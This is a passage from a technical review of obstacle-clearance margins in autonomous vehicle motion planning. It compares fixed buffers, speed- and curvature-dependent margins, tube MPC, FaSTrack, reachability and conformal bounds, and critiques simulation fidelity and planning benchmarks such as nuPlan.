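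Errors of this size occur in practice. The small car of Saeed and colleagues had no speed feedback and drove at 0.40 to 0.67 m/s when the software asked for at most 0.35 m/s. In its fastest configuration it finished a 10.6 m route in about 16 s, instead of the 30 s or more it would have taken at the commanded speed. Yet its root-mean-square nearest-point error was only 0.057 m. The full-size race car's speed was off by a persistent 4 m/s, so its position along the track drifted another 4 m from a timed plan every second. Neither error mattered with stationary obstacles, but either would make a prediction about a moving one useless.

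Heading error can also cause a collision that can't be predicted from the position error alone. The front corners of a typical passenger car are nearly 4 m ahead of the rear axle, so they swing about 2 cm to the side if the heading is off by 0.3°, and more than 30 cm if it is off by 5°. An engineer who wants to predict collisions should record the loss of clearance for the whole body, meaning the planned clearance minus the actual clearance.

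### One fault at a time in a parking simulation

Shi (2026), in *Dynamics-Aware Adaptive Corridors*, measured this loss of clearance for a range of faults. The paper's planner produces parking manoeuvres at up to 2.5 m/s and guarantees that the whole car body stays clear of obstacles if the car moves exactly as the kinematic bicycle model predicts. Shi simulated 219 of these manoeuvres with an LQR tracker, giving the car one fault at a time.

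Without a fault, the car stayed within 0.1 mm of its path and never hit anything. The table shows, for each margin the planner had to keep, in how many of the 219 cases the car hit an obstacle in at least one run. In the last column, the planner also used only 90% of the car's limits on acceleration and steering rate.

| Fault in the simulated car | 2 cm margin | 5 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm, 90% of limits |
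|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelbase 5% longer | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Delay of 0.1 s | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position noise 5 cm, heading noise 0.5° | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering lag of 0.1 s | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering lag of 0.2 s | 18 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Actuators 10% weaker than planned | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Actuators 20% weaker than planned | 32 | 28 | 28 | 10 |

With a 2 cm margin, every fault caused at least one collision. A 10 cm margin was enough for small delays and noise, which produce small errors. The faults that still caused collisions at 10 cm have error distributions with much longer tails. With 0.2 s of steering lag, 95% of runs stayed within 16 cm of the path, but the worst strayed 51 cm.

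Weak actuators are different because they make the tracking error keep growing. The planner minimises time, so it tends to plan up to the car's modelled limits. A car that can deliver only 80% of those limits falls behind, and the tracker has no spare capacity to catch up. A wider margin therefore hardly helps. Raising it from 2 to 10 cm prevented only 4 of the 32 failures, while planning with 90% of the limits and a 2 cm margin prevented 20. Combining a 10 cm margin with reduced limits made the median manoeuvre only 1% longer.

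The longer wheelbase is the easiest fault to avoid, since a tape measure would show the 14 cm difference. With this fault, the car strayed at most 20 cm from its path but lost up to 32 cm of clearance, because its heading was off by as much as 5°.

A real car has several faults at once. When Shi combined the faults at their highest severity, 53 cases ended in a collision even with a 10 cm margin. The tracker did not compensate for delay and had no integral action (a correction that builds up while an error persists), so a better tracker would probably have prevented some of these failures. The tests used one vehicle model, without tyre slip, and no real car, so the counts identify dangerous faults but do not measure how often a real car would collide. Even a zero in the table is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 1.7% on similar manoeuvres.

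### Swerving around a sudden obstacle

Parking leaves time to plan, but in an emergency the planner can cause the delay. *Dodging the Moose* (Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) found this with a real 925 kg electric car. The title refers to the moose test, a sudden swerve around an obstacle. The car drove at 5, 6 or 7 m/s and detected a stationary obstacle 1.4 to 5 s before it would have collided.

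An MPC planner ran five times a second and predicted the car's motion with a simple kinematic model. A separate controller with a nonlinear tyre model turned the planned accelerations into steering. The optimisation had to stop after 10 iterations to finish in time. MPC planners normally start their search from the previous solution, but a plan for an empty road is a poor starting point when an obstacle has just appeared. The search often stopped at a bad plan, typically one with far more steering than necessary.

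Gharavi and colleagues therefore added a second planner that needs no search. It calculates in advance how far the car can move sideways in a given time when steering as fast and as far as possible, then works out what fraction of that manoeuvre is needed to avoid the obstacle. The software blends the two plans, relying more on the second when the MPC solution is late or close to the steering limit.

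With the combined planner, the car avoided the obstacle in all nine runs shown, three at each speed. In the hardest run, which gave 1.4 s of warning and required 95% of the maximum swerve, MPC found no workable solution and the second planner steered the car past the obstacle. In two direct comparisons at 6 m/s, MPC alone steered to extremes, while the combined planner swerved more gently and stayed within the test field.

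The position data also added a delay. The satellite receiver updated once a second, so at 7 m/s the car could travel 7 m between position fixes. Gharavi and colleagues saw the effect after the car passed the obstacle, when it was slow to start back towards its original line, especially at higher speed. On a real road, this would keep the car in the oncoming lane for longer.

The planners accelerated in the hardest cases, and Gharavi and colleagues present this as a potential solution when the steering limits are too tight. That conclusion needs caution. Going faster moves the car sideways more quickly for the same steering angle, but the car also reaches the obstacle sooner. In the kinematic bicycle model, the sideways movement available over a distance d is about κd²/2 at any speed, and a steering-rate limit or understeer reduces it as speed rises. Full steering in this car at 7 m/s would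 already require about 8.9 m/s² of sideways acceleration, close to the grip limit of a dry road. The higher speed also makes the impact harder if the swerve fails.

Nine successful runs are compatible with a collision rate of up to 34%, and Gharavi and colleagues don't report how far the car strayed from its planned path. The tests do show that a planner that works in ordinary driving can fail to produce any usable path in an emergency, before tracking error has any effect.

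## Setting the distance from obstacles

The distance a planner keeps from obstacles has to cover the largest tracking error the car will have near them, but any extra distance can rule out gaps the car could have used. The simplest method keeps the same distance everywhere. Others adjust it to the speed, the manoeuvre or the tracker, and some of these come with a proof that the distance is large enough, under assumptions that may not hold for a real car.

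### A fixed buffer

The planner enlarges every obstacle by a fixed distance and then searches as usual. On an occupancy grid, it marks every free cell within that distance of an occupied one as occupied. If the collision check covers the robot with spheres, as DiTree's does, the planner can add the same distance to each sphere's radius instead.

This works only if the tracking error never exceeds the buffer. The buffer is also the same size everywhere, so a distance chosen for fast bends rules out narrow gaps that the car could pass through at walking pace.

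Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design*, measured this trade-off in simulation. A round Segway robot with a radius of 0.38 m crossed 1,000 random rooms full of boxes at up to 1.25 m/s. RRT and nonlinear model predictive control (NMPC) planned its path. Both planners had the full room layout from the start and 10 s to plan every half second of driving, so computing time was not a limit. Kousik and colleagues measure the buffer from the robot's centre, so the table also gives the margin left outside the robot's body.

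| Buffer | Margin outside the body | RRT: reached goal | RRT: crashed | NMPC: reached goal | NMPC: crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 m | 2 cm | 83.6% | 3.6% | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| 0.45 m | 7 cm | 86.2% | 1.4% | 97.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.50 m | 12 cm | 81.9% | 0.4% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.65 m | 27 cm | 71.9% | 0% | 83.5% | 0% |

The first 5 cm of extra margin cut NMPC's crashes from 117 to 6. The last 15 cm removed four crashes for each planner, but 100 fewer RRT runs and 125 fewer NMPC runs reached the goal. Some rooms had no way through, so even a perfect planner might not reach the goal in every run.

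Kousik and colleagues attribute the absence of crashes with a 0.65 m buffer to the robot's braking distance of 0.625 m. However, the robot's body takes up 0.38 m of that buffer, leaving 0.27 m, which is too short for a robot driving straight at a box to stop. The absence of crashes in the tests therefore does not guarantee that this buffer is safe. The simulated robot also followed the same detailed equations that both planners used, apart from numerical error, so a real robot would probably need a larger buffer.

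Some crashes were unrelated to the size of the tracking error. If a planner found no new path in time, the robot braked along its old one, with no guarantee that it could do so safely. A larger buffer can make it more likely that the planner finds no path. In a second simulation, a car-like Rover 0.5 m long and 0.29 m wide drove along a road with three obstacles. RRT never crashed with any buffer tested. NMPC crashed once in 3,000 runs, with the largest buffer. The buffer had enlarged the obstacles so much that no feasible path remained, and the Rover hit the edge of the road while braking.

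### A margin that grows with speed and curvature

Lyu and Liu use the scaling of the drift formula to set the margin at each point on the path:

$$m = a\,v^2|\kappa|$$

Here v is the planned speed, κ is the planned curvature, and a is a constant for one car and one planning horizon. The planner calculates the margin m at every step and narrows the lane by that amount, which adds almost no computation. The margin is zero on a straight road.

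One comparison of a variable margin with a fixed one covered 20 combinations of speed (12 to 18 m/s) and curvature, all with a 1.5 s horizon and a fixed steering angle. A case counted as safe if the margin was at least as large as the drift. The fixed margin was 1.94 m, the worst-case drift. Both margins were safe in all 20 cases, but on average the fixed margin exceeded the drift by 1.19 m and the variable margin by 0.19 m.

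Lyu and Liu chose a = 0.404 as the smallest value that covers these same 20 cases, so the perfect score was guaranteed and only the saved space is informative. Drift grows faster than v², so the same constant would probably be too small at 20 m/s.

They also offer a value for a that needs no simulation:

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{v_c^2}{v_{\max}^2}\right)T^2$$

where v_c is the characteristic speed, v_max the car's top speed and T the horizon. For v_max = 18 m/s this gives 0.625, which covers every case in their speed sweep. But the formula is unsafe for slower cars. If the planner never exceeds 12 m/s, the characteristic speed of the example car, a is zero and so is the margin, although the simulated car drifted 0.42 m at that speed.

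Margins calculated from uncorrected drift are also too large for a car with a tracker. At 15 m/s on a curvature of 0.015 per metre, 0.404 v²κ is 1.36 m. A car 1.96 m wide in the middle of a 3.47 m lane has about 0.75 m on each side, so the planner would reject this ordinary bend. With pure pursuit and a 10 m look-ahead, the example car runs wide by at most 0.50 m in this bend, so *a* is about 0.15.

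An engineer should therefore fit a to recorded tracking error, and add a constant for errors that don't disappear on a straight road:

$$m = m_0 + a\,v^2|\kappa|$$

The constant m₀ covers steering offset, sensor noise and delay.

### Tube control

Tube model predictive control (tube MPC) plans a path with a simplified model and uses a feedback controller to keep the real car within a region around that path, called the tube. If the disturbances stay within a known limit, the car cannot leave the tube, so the planner only has to keep the whole tube clear of obstacles. The standard version has a tube of constant size, which must be large enough for the worst conditions.

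Lyu and Liu compared their margin with a simplified form of tube MPC, in which the tube is a constant margin for the highest speed and sharpest bend in the test. They ran the same controller with four kinds of margin in nine bends, at 13 to 17 m/s:

| Margin | Average size | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 cm | 9 of 9 |
| Learned from errors during the run | 1.8 cm | 9 of 9 |
| Speed and curvature | 3.8 cm | 9 of 9 |
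| Constant tube | 5.8 cm | 9 of 9 |

The test cannot show which margin protects best, because the car was also safe without any margin. The lane allowed the car to stray 16 cm, and tracking error stayed within 5.3 cm because the controller's model matched the simulated car exactly. In the hardest bend, the margin learned during the run reached only 4.1 cm, less than the tracking error, so that margin would have been too small in a tighter lane.

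The fitted constant in this test was 0.0134, about a thirtieth of the 0.404 without feedback. A real car with an imperfect model will need a value between the two, which can only be found by measurement.

### Tracking error bounds from a pursuit game

A fixed margin gives stronger assurance if someone has proved that the tracking error cannot exceed it. *FaSTrack* (2017) introduced a way to calculate such a bound before the car drives, and a longer paper by Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021), also titled *FaSTrack*, extended it to more kinds of models. The method treats tracking as a game in which the planner's simplified car moves to increase the distance between the two cars, and the realistic car moves to reduce it. Disturbances such as wind are assumed to act in the planner's favor. The tracking error bound is the largest distance the planner can force when the realistic car responds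 as well as possible.

A one-dimensional example shows where the bound comes from. Suppose the planned car can switch instantly to any speed between 4 and 6 m/s, while the real car can change its speed by only 2 m/s². The planner does the most damage by staying at 4 m/s until the real car matches it, then jumping to 6 m/s. The real car needs 1 s to catch up in speed and loses 1 m in that time. Its best defence is to drive half a metre ahead before the jump, so that it ends up half a metre behind. The bound is 0.5 m. In general it is

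$$E = \frac{h^2}{a_{\max}}$$

where h is half the planner's speed range and a_max is the car's maximum acceleration. If the planner may choose any speed from 0 to 6 m/s, h is 3 m/s and the bound grows to 4.5 m. Restricting the planner can therefore shrink the bound much more than improving the car.

For a car that also steers, the game has no such simple solution. Chen and colleagues solve it numerically:

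1. Subtract the planner's equations from the realistic car's equations, which leaves equations for the relative state r (the difference in position and heading, plus the car's own speed and turning rate).
2. On a grid over all relative states, calculate the largest error the planner can force from each one:

$$V(r) = \max_{\text{planner, disturbance}}\;\min_{\text{tracker}}\;\max_{t}\;\ell(r(t))$$

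where ℓ is the squared distance between the two cars. This requires solving a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a partial differential equation used in optimal control.

3. Find the smallest value of V. The relative states with that value form the bound, and the car never leaves them if it starts there and the tracker responds optimally.
4. Store the slope of V, which gives the best tracking command for every relative state.
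5. While driving, enlarge the obstacles by the bound and plan as usual. Any tracker will do while the error is small, but near the edge of the bound the stored commands must take over.

The bound applies to the optimal tracker, so an engineer who uses the bound but keeps tracking with pure pursuit loses the guarantee.

In the car example, the planner moves at a constant 0.1 units of distance per second and the realistic car has limited acceleration. The bound on tracking error was 0.065, about the same as the radius of the planner's tightest turn (0.067). In simulation the error stayed below 0.05 because the disturbances were random and the planner's motion was not chosen to evade the car. The car model has no tyre forces, so any tyre slip would have to fit within the small disturbances it allows.

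The calculation took about 23 hours for five state variables, a number Chen and colleagues describe as the limit for this method. They also used the method with RRT for a quadrotor whose ten variables separate into smaller groups. *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using Deepreach* (2024) combines the game with DeepReach, a method for problems with more variables.

The game can also show that the real car cannot keep up with the planner, even when the car responds perfectly. In that case, V keeps growing instead of converging, and the bound holds only for a limited time. Shi's parking simulations had a similar problem when the actuators were weak. Chen and colleagues suggest adjusting the planning model until V converges.

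Kousik and colleagues criticise the method for letting its planner do anything, which means the bound has to cover manoeuvres no sensible planner would choose and the robot can get stuck. They also point out that the numerical solution is not proved to err on the safe side.

### Reachable sets with a braking fallback

Reachability-based trajectory design (RTD), the method of Kousik and colleagues, avoids some of this waste by restricting the planner to one family of manoeuvres. For the Rover, three numbers describe a manoeuvre: its initial turning rate, its final heading and its speed.

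Before driving, the engineer measures how far the robot strays when it tracks these manoeuvres and fits a curve that bounds the error over time. The software then calculates the forward reachable set, which contains every position that any part of the body could reach during each manoeuvre, including the error. While driving, it repeats four steps:

1. Turn the nearby obstacles into a finite set of points, spaced closely enough that no part of the body can slip between them.
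2. For each point, rule out every manoeuvre whose reachable set contains it.
3. Choose the best remaining manoeuvre.
4. If none turns up within the time limit, brake along the previous manoeuvre.

Every manoeuvre is long enough for the robot to stop within its reachable set, so the fallback is safe as well. This requires the robot to see far enough ahead:

$$D \ge (T + \tau)\,v_{\max} + 2\varepsilon$$

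where T is the length of a plan in seconds, τ the time allowed for planning, v_max the top speed and ε the largest error in the robot's predicted position. The simulated Rover needed 4 m at 2 m/s. A car at 15 m/s with T = 3 s, τ = 0.5 s and ε = 0.14 m would need about 53 m.

Kousik and colleagues compared RTD with RRT and NMPC on the same 1,000 rooms and 1,000 roads, this time with half a second to plan and a sensor range of 4 to 5 m. For RRT and NMPC, they kept the buffers that had worked best in the first experiment, 0.45 m for the Segway and the smallest buffer for the Rover.

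| Planner | Segway: reached goal | Segway: crashed | Rover: reached goal | Rover: crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTD | 96.3% | 0% | 95.4% | 0% |
| RRT | 78.2% | 2.4% | 97.6% | 0.1% |
| NMPC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

NMPC never crashed because its solver was too slow near obstacles and it hardly moved. Its lack of crashes therefore reflects that solver and time limit more than NMPC in general. RRT reached more goals than RTD on the road, where Kousik and colleagues could tune RRT to the regular layout. RTD sometimes stopped in front of a tight gap because its reachable set was too wide for the lane change.

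With a 0.45 m buffer, the Segway's RRT crashed more often under the time limit, as one would expect: 2.4% against the 1.4% given in their own results by buffer size. They write that it surprisingly crashed less often, but they compare the 2.4% with 3.6%, which is the rate for the 0.40 m buffer. They did not run RRT with the 0.65 m buffer under the time limit. RTD would probably still have reached more goals, but the experiment does not show that it is safer than RRT with a generous buffer.

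The hardware runs had no collisions. The Segway drove through a room of randomly placed boxes, though Kousik and colleagues don't say how many times. The Rover drove 26 times along a 7 m mock road at 1 to 1.5 m/s, past one to three cardboard boxes. Zero collisions in 26 runs is compatible with a collision rate of up to 13%.

The proof covers any manoeuvre in the family and any arrangement of stationary obstacles, as long as the tracking error stays within the fitted curve. The curve comes from recorded runs, and Kousik and colleagues checked the braking controller by testing, not by proof. On a slippery floor or with worn tyres, the error could exceed the curve, and the planner would give no warning. The simulated robot behaved exactly like the model behind the curve, so the thousands of simulated runs did not test the assumption that the error stays within it.

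### Learned trackers with a certificate

Neural networks can replace the grid that limits FaSTrack. *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking* (Li, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) trains two networks together. One is the tracker, and the other uses the tracking error to calculate V, a measure of how far the car is from its plan. If V falls whenever it is 1 or more, a car that starts in the region where V is below 1 can never leave it. The training also fits the smallest possible ellipse around this region, and the planner uses the ellipse as its margin.

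Training on samples cannot prove that V always falls. A solver therefore searches for a counterexample, meaning a combination of error, planned command and disturbance for which V does not fall or the error lies outside the ellipse. Any counterexample goes into the training data, and training continues. If the solver finds none, the bound holds for the modelled car within the range searched, up to the solver's numerical precision.

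In one example, Li and colleagues used a dynamic bicycle model to simulate a 1,670 kg car tracking a path from a planner that ignores tyre slip. The car followed the path closely, but they don't give the bound for it in metres. They tested obstacle avoidance only with a simulated quadrotor and leave real robots to future work.

Anyone using this method should check how the training ended, because the published algorithm also returns its networks when it reaches the maximum number of rounds. If the solver is still finding counterexamples at that point, there is no certificate. A valid certificate applies only to the car described by the equations, so the difference between that car and the real one has to fit within the assumed disturbances.

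### Bounds from recorded runs

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns recorded errors into a bound for the next run. It needs no model of the car and no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, use it to set the margin for any planner, including RRT:

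1. Collect N planning problems of the kind the robot will meet, plan a path for each and execute the plans on the real robot.
2. Score each problem by the largest distance between the planned and actual states at the same moment.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted failure rate.
4. Enlarge the obstacles and shrink the goal region by that score.

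With 39 runs and α = 5%, the margin is the 38th smallest score, which is the second largest. The next run then stays within the margin with a probability of at least 95%. The method needs at least 19 runs for a 95% guarantee, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. With fewer runs, it gives no finite margin.

The guarantee requires the new problem to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. If the runs took place on dry tarmac, the guarantee doesn't cover driving in rain. The probability is also an average over all problems. If 4% of a car's trips include a hairpin and the car exceeds its margin at every hairpin, a 95% guarantee can still hold. Natraj and colleagues state that their guarantee does not apply to each task individually.

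In their proof, Natraj and colleagues score each problem by the worst of all the command sequences that the planner could have chosen. In practice, they use a limited selection because nobody can execute every sequence, so the planner may later choose one that behaves worse than any they tried.

Replaying planned commands without a tracker measures model mismatch, not tracking error. A margin set this way would usually be much larger than necessary for a car with a tracker. An engineer can instead follow the same procedure with the tracker running and score each run by its largest loss of clearance, which also accounts for heading error. To keep the calibration runs harmless, the obstacles can exist only in software.

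The score should cover the whole run, because bounding each time step separately takes many more runs. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes the separate bounds, whose failure rates are added up. For a total failure rate of 5% over 30 steps, each step may fail only 0.17% of the time, which takes at least 599 runs, compared with 19 for a single score. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) uses one score for the whole trajectory of a learned planner. It scales the errors before taking the largest, so the margin can be narrow at the start of the plan and wider towards the end.

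Calculating a separate bound for each group of situations partly solves the hairpin problem. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) predicts an upper limit on a car's sideways deviation for different levels of sideways acceleration and for healthy and degraded vehicles. In its example, a parked vehicle blocks the lane, and the software compares each limit with the 0.75 m of room on either side of a 1.96 m wide car in a 3.47 m lane. The car then either changes lanes at a suitable acceleration or stops behind the obstacle. Each group needs enough runs of its own, so dividing the situations more finely requires more testing.

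The same statistics can check a finished controller. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) applies them to complete simulated runs of a learned tracker, with random starting points and disturbances.

### Clearance learned from examples

A learned planner can learn from its training data to keep its distance from obstacles, as DiTree's network probably did, or to pass close to them. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a planner to imitate PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver for the CARLA simulator. PDM-Lite passes very close to obstacles, and the learned planner sometimes grazed them, most often because it returned to its lane too early after passing.

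By elimination, the cause is small errors in the paths the network predicts. PDM-Lite's paths passed so close to obstacles that a slightly inaccurate copy could touch one. Perception was not the cause, because the planner received the exact positions of the objects around it. Gerstenecker and colleagues also rule out the tracker, since PDM-Lite uses the same one without this problem.

They suggest training on examples with larger margins and accepting less efficient driving, but they did not test this. They also did not count the grazes, so it is unclear how many collisions a larger margin would prevent.

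Even with better examples, a network learns a typical distance, not a minimum, so it can still plan a path that touches an obstacle in a situation unlike its training data. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the car closer to a construction site than usual, the network kept to its familiar lane change and planned a path into the obstacle. A collision check with a margin would have rejected that path. Training data with more clearance still helps, because more of the network's paths then pass the check.

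### A margin budget for a narrow gap

Suppose a car 1.96 m wide has to pass between a parked van and a wall. The budget below adds up the errors on each side for two speeds. The tracking error at 3 m/s is 0.15 m, because Kong and colleagues' Hyundai stayed within that distance of its path in a bend. The localisation error is 0.10 m, which is what Kousik and colleagues allowed for their robots. The other figures are illustrative, and an engineer should replace all of them with measurements.

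| Per side | At 3 m/s | At 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Largest tracking error | 0.15 m | 0.06 m |
| Heading error of 1° or 0.5°, at the front corner | 0.07 m | 0.03 m |
| Localisation error | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Margin | 0.32 m | 0.19 m |
| Narrowest gap allowed | 2.60 m | 2.34 m |

A 2.80 m gap leaves 0.42 m on each side of the car, which is 0.10 m more than the margin needed at 3 m/s. A 2.50 m gap leaves only 0.27 m on each side. The car would fit if it followed its path exactly, but this clearance is 0.05 m less than the margin at 3 m/s, so the planner has to treat the gap as closed.

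Constant errors should be added in full, and only the random remainder should be combined by taking the square root of the sum of the squares. That formula suits independent errors that vary randomly around zero. A steering offset meets neither condition, because it always pushes the car to the same side and turns its heading as well. Applying the formula to all the errors gives only 0.19 m, which would fit in the gap, but the steering offset makes that figure invalid.

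Adding all three figures may not be safe either. If each is a 95% bound, their sum is guaranteed to hold only 85% of the time. Measuring the loss of clearance directly in test runs avoids this problem, because a single bound then covers both tracking and heading error.

When the gap is closed at the current speed, the planner has several options, roughly in this order:

1. Slow down. At 1 m/s, the 2.50 m gap has 8 cm to spare on each side, provided that test runs at that speed support the smaller errors.
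2. Straighten the approach. Tracking error is usually largest just after a bend, so the car should be lined up well before it reaches the van.
3. Measure the gap with the car's own sensors. Localisation error matters when the van and wall come from a stored map. If a laser scanner sees both sides directly, the error in the measured distance replaces it, which may be only a few centimetres.
4. Take another route, or stop and ask a person for help.

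The planner also has to make this decision early enough. At 3 m/s, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 3 m to stop.

A planner can also send the car through a gap that the margin should rule out, even if nobody intended it to. Many optimisation-based planners treat the margin as a soft constraint, which they can violate for a penalty. Lyu and Liu's controller has a soft constraint, which keeps the solver from failing when no path satisfies every limit. If the penalty is too low, however, the car will drive through the 2.50 m gap at 3 m/s because stopping carries a larger penalty. The planner should therefore report every violated margin as a failure to find a path, so that the car slows down or stops.

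## Testing in simulation and on the track

A safety margin has to cover the errors the real car makes, so engineers need to measure those errors before the car drives near solid obstacles. They can run thousands of tests in simulation, but a simulation only approximates the car. Track tests use the real car, but a team can complete only a few dozen runs a day.

### A test sequence

1. Simulate a richer car than the planning model. If the planner uses a kinematic bicycle, the simulated car needs tyre slip, steering lag and delay. The planner and tracker should be the same software, with the same settings, that will run on the real car.
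2. Inject faults. Change one property of the simulated car at a time, and increase the change until the car touches an obstacle. Then combine the faults.
3. Drive the real car on a closed track. Start slowly, with obstacles that exist only in software, and then use soft ones such as foam blocks, cardboard boxes or a dummy.
4. Compare the simulated and real errors for the same planned paths. If the real errors are larger, correct the simulator, then check it on runs that played no part in the correction.

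Many published tests skip step 1, including Lyu and Liu's margin test and the simulations by Kousik and colleagues. These tests can reveal mistakes in the planner, but the tracking error they produce is too small to use for setting a margin.

### How detailed the simulated car has to be

The best evidence comes from a driverless Dallara AV-21 race car that reached 267 km/h and 15 m/s² of sideways acceleration while lapping Monza in June 2023. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2024) fed the planned path from that lap to the same tracking software, with the same settings, and replaced only the car with a simulated one. Their full model has 14 degrees of freedom, separate suspension at each wheel, nonlinear tyres, and a steering actuator with delay and lag, and it runs in real time on a laptop processor.

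They then simplified the model in different ways and simulated the lap 30 times with each version. The table compares the largest sideways distance from the planned path in simulation with the largest on the real lap.

| Simulated car | Average miss |
|---|---|
| Full model | about 0.1 m |
| Steering, engine and brakes respond instantly | about 0.1 m |
| 10% less downforce | about 0.1 m |
| No shift of weight between the wheels | about 0.2 m |
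| Simpler nonlinear tyre formula | 0.3 to 0.4 m |
| Linear tyres | 0.3 to 0.4 m |
| Single-track (one front and one rear wheel) | 0.3 to 0.4 m |

The gap of 0.3 to 0.4 m between simulated and real tracking error was more than 40% of the real value. Every model tended to underestimate the error, except one with 10% less tyre grip. An engineer who set the margin directly from a single-track simulation of this car would therefore have made it about 0.3 to 0.4 m too small.

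Sagmeister and colleagues also compared the whole error profile around the lap. By that measure the model with linear tyres did worst, with a discrepancy three times that of the full model. The model without weight shift did about as well as the full one.

The 0.1 m figure is probably too favourable. The team had no tyre data for the race car, so they started from a road tyre and adjusted it until the simulated car and tracker together matched the recorded data. They did not refit the simplified models, and a refitted single-track model might have come closer. The comparison also used only one real lap. The largest error always occurred at the same place on the track, and the full model could fit the data there better only by fitting the rest of the lap worse. Sagmeister and colleagues suspect wind or dirt on the road at that spot, but had no data to check this.

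The study repeated the same path at scaled speeds to see how the results depend on speed. There were no real laps to compare these runs with, so the full model was the reference. The whole study took over 550 runs. Near the car's limit, reducing grip by 10% changed the error profile more than 18 times as much as any of the simplifications did. At low acceleration, the grip reduction had a smaller effect than any of them. Leaving out the actuator delay made about the same difference at every speed until just before the limit.

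The first things to add to a simulator are steering delay and lag, which matter at any speed and need only a simple model. For fast driving, a measured friction value matters more than a detailed suspension model. Sagmeister and colleagues advise against single-track models and linear tyres for testing controllers. A planner can still use them because its model has to run quickly, but the simulated car has to be realistic.

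Their robust tracker was designed to tolerate disturbances and model errors, and they expect a simpler tracker to show larger differences between the models. They also expect similar trends on other vehicles, although a passenger car has a much softer suspension than theirs.

### Faults to inject

Maghsoumi and Fallah recommend stress tests with added delay, noise in the position estimate, a slower control loop, changed friction and partial loss of sensor data. The table adds steering offset and weak actuators, which mattered in earlier sections. The values in the table are judgements, and measurements from the actual car should replace them.

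| Fault | Values to try |
|---|---|
| Age of the position estimate | 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 s |
| Noise in the position estimate | 5 and 10 cm |
| No new position | for 0.5 and 1 s |
| Rate of steering commands | 20, 10 and 3 per second |
| Tyre grip | 10%, 30% and 50% lower |
| Steering offset at the front wheels | 0.2°, 0.5° and 1° |
| Steering and braking | 10% and 20% weaker than planned |

The useful result is the smallest fault that causes a collision, compared with the value measured on the car. If collisions begin at 0.25 s of delay and the car has 0.2 s, the margin is only 0.05 s, even though the car passes every test at its normal settings.

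Maghsoumi and Fallah warn that racing controllers often fail suddenly rather than gradually as delay grows. For example, pure pursuit with a 5 m look-ahead at 15 m/s becomes unstable at about 0.17 s of delay, so the car stays on the road in a test at 0.1 s but leaves it in a test at 0.2 s. Tests should therefore use small steps in delay near the value measured on the car.

Rare slow cycles can destabilise a car near its limits, so Maghsoumi and Fallah recommend reporting the 95th and 99th percentiles of computing time as well as the average. The most direct way to measure these percentiles is to run the planner and tracker on the car's own computer while a second computer simulates the car.

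### What planning benchmarks leave out

Published planners usually have a benchmark score, often from nuPlan, which replays scenes from 1,282 hours of recorded city driving. The planner under test controls one car, and the other road users either repeat their recorded motion or follow simple rules.

nuPlan uses a fixed LQR tracker to compute the commands for following the planned path, and a fixed kinematic bicycle model to move the car. Karnchanachari and colleagues require a controller so that a planner can't score well by returning a path no car could drive. But the simulated car never understeers, so a planner that takes a bend far too fast for real tyres loses points for comfort or the speed limit while the car stays on the path.

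The benchmark includes tracking error, but the error comes from the tracker. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) showed this by replaying the human driver's actual path, which should be close to the best possible plan. It replayed the path with the standard tracker, with iterative LQR (which repeatedly recomputes its linear model around its latest solution), and with perfect tracking, which places the car on the path.

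| Tracker | Overall score | Collision score | Staying on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LQR | 93.53 | 98.79 | 97.94 |
| Iterative LQR | 96.24 | 99.55 | 99.55 |
| Perfect tracking | 96.39 | 99.78 | 99.46 |

All scores are out of 100, and the other road users repeated their recorded motion. The standard LQR tracker lowers the human driver's score by almost 3 points. That is more than the gap between the leading planners, the rule-based PDM-Closed at 92.84 and the best version of Jaeger and colleagues' learned planner at 93.87. Their planner issues driving commands itself, so part of its lead may come from avoiding the tracker. They argue that a benchmark shouldn't build the controller into the simulation.

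The learned planner in *RAD-LAD* (2026) gained 4.07% when iterative LQR replaced the standard tracker, although this replacement departs from the official rules. *nuPlan-R* (2025) makes the other road users more realistic but keeps the LQR tracker and the kinematic bicycle model. Rule-based planners lost their advantage in the new traffic, so planner rankings can change even when the simulated car stays the same.

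*nuTruck* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for heavy trucks, replaces the car in nuPlan's scenes with a truck that has three axles, nonlinear tyres and shifting wheel loads. An iterative LQR tracker following collision-free paths scored 96.24 with the standard car and 77.55 with the truck, which often came close to rolling over. Adding rollover prevention to the tracker made the truck more stable but less accurate in following its path, and the score fell to 74.36. Part of the 19-point drop from car to truck is due to the truck being longer and wider, rather than to the richer model. The result still shows that a path can pass the collision check even though the vehicle shouldn't drive it.

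### Rankings that depend on the benchmark

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) reports tests of sixteen textbook planners on three benchmarks in November 2026. Each planner combines one of four ways of finding a path, such as RRT* (a version of RRT that keeps improving its search tree), with one of four ways of choosing the motion along that path. The tests also included UniAD, a learned system that turns camera images into a planned path.

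| Planner | nuScenes: distance from the human's path | nuPlan, standard scenes | nuPlan, hard scenes | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice along the route | 0.735 m | 90.0 | 79.3 | 34.9 |
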